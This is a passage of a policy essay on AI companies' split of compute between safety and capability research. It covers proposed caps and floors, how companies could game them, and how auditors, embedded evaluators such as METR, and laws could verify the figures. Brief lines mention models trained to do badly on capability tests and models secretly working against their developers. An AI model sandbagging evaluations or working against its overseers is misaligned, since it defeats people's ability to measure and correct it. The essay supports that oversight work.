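He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems that researchers now need to study. Current models do show them, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But Dean and Larsen think the year gained by their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up stricter and longer-lasting rules. Whether such a delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how quickly alignment research can produce results.

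Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose or delay its benefits.

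### Objections to slowing down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A voluntary cap could protect the leaders. If one company has twice as much compute as another, a 15% cap on both preserves its two-to-one advantage in capability research. This is a reason for governments to set the limits, which Amodei also supports in his November essay.

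Another objection is that a cap could let China overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead in capabilities, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods, which would no longer be advancing. A cap would only slow US companies, so the lead would shrink more gradually than if they stopped.

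*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might delay progress less than it seems to, since OpenAI had already lost weeks to months to failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Slowing down would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft.

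The advantage is smaller for individual companies. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Under a 15% cap, the US company could use compute equal to 52.5% of the Chinese company's total for capability research. The US company would keep up if the Chinese company used half its compute for capability research, but not if it used two thirds. A unilateral 15% cap is therefore close to the strictest cap that Parrack's argument can support, unless US companies share their research.

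A slowdown could also make later progress more abrupt. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to another AI Futures Project plan, in which the US and China agree to pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centres. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

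The one-year cap poses a smaller risk of the same kind. If a company's capability research suddenly went from 15% of its compute back to 66%, the compute for that research would rise 4.4-fold, and by the same rule progress would become about 2.8 times as fast. Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps.

### Relabelling, waste and outside compute

Companies could comply with either kind of rule without doing what its supporters want. Under a 25% floor, the company with 400 units of R&D compute needs 100 units of safety work. If it uses only 24 units for safety, it has a reason to relabel reliability engineering as safety research. It could also count monitoring. A system like OpenAI's, which adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers, would contribute 40 units if it covered 200 units of R&D. Monitoring is safety work, but it isn't the research that Bengio and colleagues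 mainly wanted.

A floor also rewards waste. When a company makes its monitoring more efficient, its safety share falls, and it has to make up the difference with other safety work. It could avoid this by keeping the inefficient method, or fill the gap with huge evaluations that produce no useful information. If the floor applies only to a company's own R&D compute, paying another company to run 100 units of capability experiments reduces the safety work required of the first company by 25 units.

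To stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety work, the AI Futures Project would require them to publish the results of all work that counts towards the safety floor, and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, because publishing the code could reveal trade secrets. The group would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it to 25% once the system worked. Publication would do much less to prevent waste, because a company could run useless experiments and publish those too.

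A cap, by contrast, tempts companies to describe capability research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield try to prevent this with a definition that counts doubtful work as capability research. Companies can also benefit from wasting compute under a cap. If the limit is 15% of all compute, a company that adds 100 units of free chatbot use can use 15 more units for capability research. Adding 100 units of idle chips would have the same effect if the total included them. Some waste might be unintentional, because chips that a company bought or leased for training may not suit customers. As Gan notes, Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that a change in its needs could leave it with unsuitable infrastructure.

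Capability research can also move outside the company. A supplier could run experiments or generate training data, or the company could train on its customers' conversations with its models. Dean and Larsen count customer conversations used in training as capability research. They are especially worried about companies using outside compute or misclassifying work, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They want companies to state explicitly that they do neither. The AI Futures Project's August plan would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

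These proposals specify several terms that OpenAI's 20% pledge left out. They all apply to a total that grows with the company, which avoids the confusion over compute "secured to date".

| Term | Bengio and colleagues' floor | AI Futures Project's August floors | Dean and Larsen's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | AI R&D budget | All compute | All compute, adjusted for chip type |
| Period | Not stated | From about the time AI automates coding, with adjustments | From January 2027 in the delay estimate, with reports about every two weeks |
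| Recipient | Not stated | The company's researchers or outside non-profits | No required recipient |
| What counts | A list of research problems, plus ethical use | Work that the company publishes | Any work that improves capabilities counts towards the limit |
| Who reports | Not stated | Outside auditors check the shares | The company reports and an outside auditor checks |
| What happens on failure | Not stated | Government penalties are possible | Legal liability for false reports |

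ptd's proposal replaces a starting date with a capability score, so the floor would arrive sooner if progress were faster. The score would have to include models that companies use only internally, or a company could delay the floor by not releasing its best one. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests, which the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect.

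## How outsiders could check a company's figures

To check what share of its compute a company uses for safety work, an outsider has to find out how much compute the company has, what kinds of jobs run on it, and what those jobs are for. Large amounts of compute are difficult to hide because the chips leave purchase records, fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity. The kind of job affects how the chips work together, and instruments can measure this. A job's purpose is the hardest to establish because it may have no physical effect. A run that trains a coding agent to admit failure can use the same chips, software and electricity as one that trains it to finish more tasks. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the training data and the scoring or ask the researchers, and the company controls access to all of these.

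| Question | Useful evidence | What often remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute does the company have? | Accounts, chip orders, satellite images, power use | Chips that it rents or shares with a parent company |
| What kind of job is running? | Measurements of chips and networks, job records | Whether a model is writing for a customer or a researcher |
| What is the job for? | Code, data, project plans, interviews with staff | How to count work that helps both safety and capabilities |

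### Accounts and share-sale filings

Financial auditors already check some of the figures outsiders want by comparing a company's reported costs with its contracts, invoices and payments. When MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares, their filings gave totals for R&D compute that outsiders could otherwise only have guessed. Anthropic's filing is less useful because its compute and infrastructure expense also includes the cost of serving customers.

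Company accounts usually don't separate safety research from other R&D, since accounting rules require companies to report the cost of research but not its purpose. An accountant can confirm that a company paid $50 million for a cluster without knowing whether the experiments on it were safety research. If a company chose to report a safety figure, its auditor would need a definition of safety work and people who could apply it.

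Outsiders can also use a company's accounts to check its other figures. Suppose a company's job records add up to 1 billion H100-hours in a quarter, and it pays an average of $2 per hour. Its accounts should show about $2 billion of compute costs. If they show $3 billion, the records may be missing a third of the compute. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as higher prices or rented chips that sat idle, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

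Spending figures would be more informative if companies broke them down. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, suggested tracking the company's spending on the various inputs to AI research as a possible early sign of faster progress. These figures could show whether R&D compute was growing faster than staff costs, but not how much of the compute went to safety.

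### Measurements of chips and data centres

Outsiders can estimate a company's compute without its help, but only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top of that range is 50% higher than the bottom. Anthropic's safety research probably takes only 2 to 5% of its compute, and nobody could detect a change in so small a share from an estimate this rough. Epoch AI also thinks the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so counting the chips in a company's own buildings can miss a lot of compute that it could rent elsewhere.

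With a company's cooperation, outsiders can measure its compute use much more precisely. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things people can verify now or soon. Outsiders could measure operations per second, memory, and the connections between devices. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas customers' requests are smaller, more independent of one another, and vary in number during the day.

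Companies run inference for their own research as well as for customers, so outsiders can't reliably estimate R&D's share of compute from training's share. Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute for training and 60% for inference, and half of the inference is internal. R&D then takes 70% of the company's compute, although an outsider's instruments would show only 40% going to training.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post about agreements between countries such as the US and China, suggests that verifying only a model's total training compute, or the fraction of compute used for training, would probably not be enough. Companies and governments that could gain a lot by breaking a rule need closer inspection than those that are only careless with their records.

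Physical measurements are most useful alongside a company's own records. They don't depend on how anyone describes a job, so outsiders can use them to check whether the records are complete. If chips in a data centre were busy for a total of 10 million hours and the records cover only 8 million, 2 million hours are unaccounted for.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic announced plans to bring in embedded evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as compute allocation. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun this kind of work. According to EconoTimes'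 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work in its offices.

People with this access can investigate what a job is for by reading the code, looking at the training data and asking the researcher why the experiment was worth running. METR's review of the February report, which came before the embedded team, shows how private details can change a public claim. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees in a survey believed its model Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold for automating research. METR learned in private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. It removed this criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

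METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic after seeing private evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August report, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR assessed research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic published its 6% figure for safety during the same period. No outsider has confirmed that figure, though dropping the check doesn't show that it was wrong. The decision also shows that a company can give evaluators wide access and still choose which questions they study.

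Anthropic also decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. It redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

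The contract for the February review gave Anthropic even broader rights, including a general power to veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions. The contract alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn. A report on compute allocation could still tell the public too little if the company let an evaluator publish the share of compute used for safety work but not the examples needed to judge that figure.

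The redactions led to a dispute with the UK Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

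Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that a member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies.

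Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer financial ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from governments or a shared fund, but neither source of funding exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

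Outside evaluators' work can be more useful if they have specific claims to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo designed this for the risk of models secretly working against their developers, but it would also suit claims about compute. An evaluator could test a claim that at least 6% of R&D GPU-hours in a given quarter went to projects meeting a published definition of safety work, but not a statement like "We take safety seriously."

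In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that people could directly verify only 21% of them, or about 13, from the information released with them. Ambiguity was one of the main problems. A company's figure for the share of compute used for safety work would also be ambiguous if the company didn't define safety work, give the total compute and state the period covered.

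### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

The most detailed plan for checking how companies divide their compute is Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), from the AI Futures Project. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the reports. The group designed VCAD mainly to enforce limits on capability research, such as the cap the group proposes, but the same records could also support a figure for safety work.

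Dean and Larsen want a company to begin by logging every job and its GPU-hours. For an R&D job, the log would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. For inference, it would include the account that sent the request, the model and the number of tokens. The company would also record whether it later used a customer's conversation in training. For a monitoring job, the log would include a link to the work it monitors. The log would normally include the text of conversations. Where the company has agreed not to keep that text, auditors would know less about what those customers did.

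The company then converts hours on different chips to a single unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. This step can change the safety share a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 10,000 H100s and capability researchers use 10,000 newer chips. Safety has half of the chips, but it has 29% of the compute if a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s and 20% if it counts as four. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

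Next, the company uses AI systems and people to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capability work broadly, so fewer jobs have to be judged by their purpose. But an auditor who wanted to know how much compute went to safety would still have to check that the remaining jobs were really for safety.

The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle. This includes spare chips kept in case others fail, broken equipment and new racks not yet in use. Leaving this idle compute out of the total would make every other share look slightly larger.

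The company would publish the results in a report about every two weeks. The report would explain how the company made its estimate and how the auditor checked it, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company counts as something other than capability research. The company would choose these at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen.

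Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this work into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and confirming that the company has no other compute. An auditor who did only the first could confirm every line of a log without discovering that it covered only half of the company's compute. Job records and interviews help mainly with the first task, while financial accounts, power use and measurements of chips help with the second.

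Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand deliberate misreporting by a company under a strict cap. With additional measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead them, but nobody has yet tested the system at full scale.

The usefulness of such a system depends partly on what the 6% is a percentage of. If the error were 6 percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. The same error would be too large for measuring most safety shares. In Dean and Larsen's example, R&D with little effect on capabilities takes only 4% of compute, so the true figure could be between zero and 10%. If the error were instead 6% of each reported figure, the true figure for a reported 15% would be at most about 16%, and the 4% would hardly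 change.

The process could make honest companies' figures more accurate even before auditors can catch a company determined to cheat. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check their own numbers more carefully if they could be liable for mistakes. Senior managers may not know how every team uses its chips, and a public report would give them a reason to find out.

### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

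Reviewers can't read the code and plans for every project, so the 30 examples in each report matter. If a share p of claimed safety compute is mislabelled, each draw has a chance p of picking a mislabelled project. The chance that at least one of the 30 draws does so is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

If 10% of the compute is mislabelled, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Reviewers who recognise a mislabelled project when they see one therefore have about a 96% chance of finding a case. At 2%, their chance is only about 45%. It is lower still if they sometimes accept a misleading description:

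| Claimed safety compute that is mislabelled | Chance of finding a case if reviewers recognise all of them | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% |

Reviewers are much less likely to miss a large project if they sample projects in proportion to compute. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects, and one of them uses half of the compute. If reviewers pick 30 projects at random, regardless of size, they have a 30% chance of including the large one. If they sample in proportion to compute, they are almost certain to include it.

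A larger sample would help with rarer mistakes. If 2% of the compute is mislabelled, reviewers need about 149 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At 30 projects every two weeks, that takes about ten weeks. Repeated samples help less if the reviewers keep making the same mistake about the same project.

Reviewers also can't tell from one mislabelled project how much compute is mislabelled in total. If they find three mislabelled projects among 30, their best estimate is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. If they find none, they still can't rule out a figure of about 9%.

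Errors of this size may be acceptable in a safety share. If a company reports that safety takes 6% of its R&D compute, and a tenth of that compute was wrongly labelled as safety work, the correct share is 5.4%. Changing the definition of safety work can alter the figure far more. The sample is better suited to catching a company that has relabelled a large part of its research, though it can't reveal compute that the company left out of the log.

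### Legal duties and penalties

California, New York and the EU don't appear to require AI companies to report how they divide their compute between safety and other work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting (2025)* lists California's SB 53, an early version of New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules and proposals that use thresholds for compute or development cost, but these thresholds only help decide which models or developers a law covers.

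| Law | What the company has to provide | Safety share required? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework for managing catastrophic risks, and reports on new models | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety documents and reports of incidents | No | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on each model, including its training compute | No | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

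The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to addressing how companies allocate compute. It asks developers of the most capable models to give the staff who manage serious risks adequate resources, including computing power, but it sets no minimum and doesn't ask companies to publish the amount.

A company that greatly inflates its published safety share might violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. A court would have to decide. The law makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a company with a vague definition of safety work would have an easier defence than one that had promised to use a precise definition.

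Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting their disclosures in the framework that SB 53 already requires. The law bars large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a commitment to report compute accurately would have some legal force. But the fine is small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would cover about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026, which came to about $4.5 million an hour.

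Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the disclosures into financial reports, or into new rules with penalties large enough to deter false figures. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a share-sale filing, and the company can be liable even if it didn't intend to deceive. The false statement has to matter to investors, though, and a company might argue that nobody bought its shares because safety received 6% of R&D compute instead of 4%. A law that directly required the figure would avoid this argument.

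The European Commission can impose much larger fines on developers that give it incorrect or misleading information when it formally asks for documents. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. This doesn't require developers to report the share of compute they spend on safety, but giving a false figure would be expensive if the Commission asked for that share as part of an investigation.

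### Confidentiality and cost

Anthropic describes information about its compute as commercially sensitive, and says this is one reason to give evaluators access to it instead of publishing everything. The concern is reasonable, because competitors could tell from reports published every two weeks when a company starts a large training run. If capability research rose from 55% to 70% of compute between two reports and stayed there for three months, competitors could guess that a new model was coming.

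A company could protect this information by publishing less detail or waiting longer. Outsiders could learn little about the timing of any run from an annual safety share, and even less from a range such as 5 to 7%. The acceptable delay depends on the purpose. An annual figure would be enough to check a four-year promise to safety researchers, but a cap on capability research needs more frequent checks because a company could do months of prohibited work before the next annual report.

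Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less essential than verification. An auditor could see the full records and tell a regulator whether the company had stayed within a limit. Publishing the definition, the error rate and a few older projects would let outsiders judge the method without seeing the company's current research.

Checking seems to cost little compared with compute. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. That is about $200 million a year each, or 0.5% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at its third-quarter rate. The money also pays for tests of models and safeguards. METR's assessment was much cheaper, taking about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

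Reviewing 30 projects every two weeks would mean 780 reviews a year. If each took one person a day, a company would need three or four full-time reviewers. Checking that the log was complete would take more people, and companies with poor records would have to build new software. The cost of all this is probably not the main obstacle, though.

Suitable reviewers may be harder to find. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. A reviewer has to understand current AI research well to judge whether an experiment is really safety research, and AI companies are trying to hire people with that knowledge.
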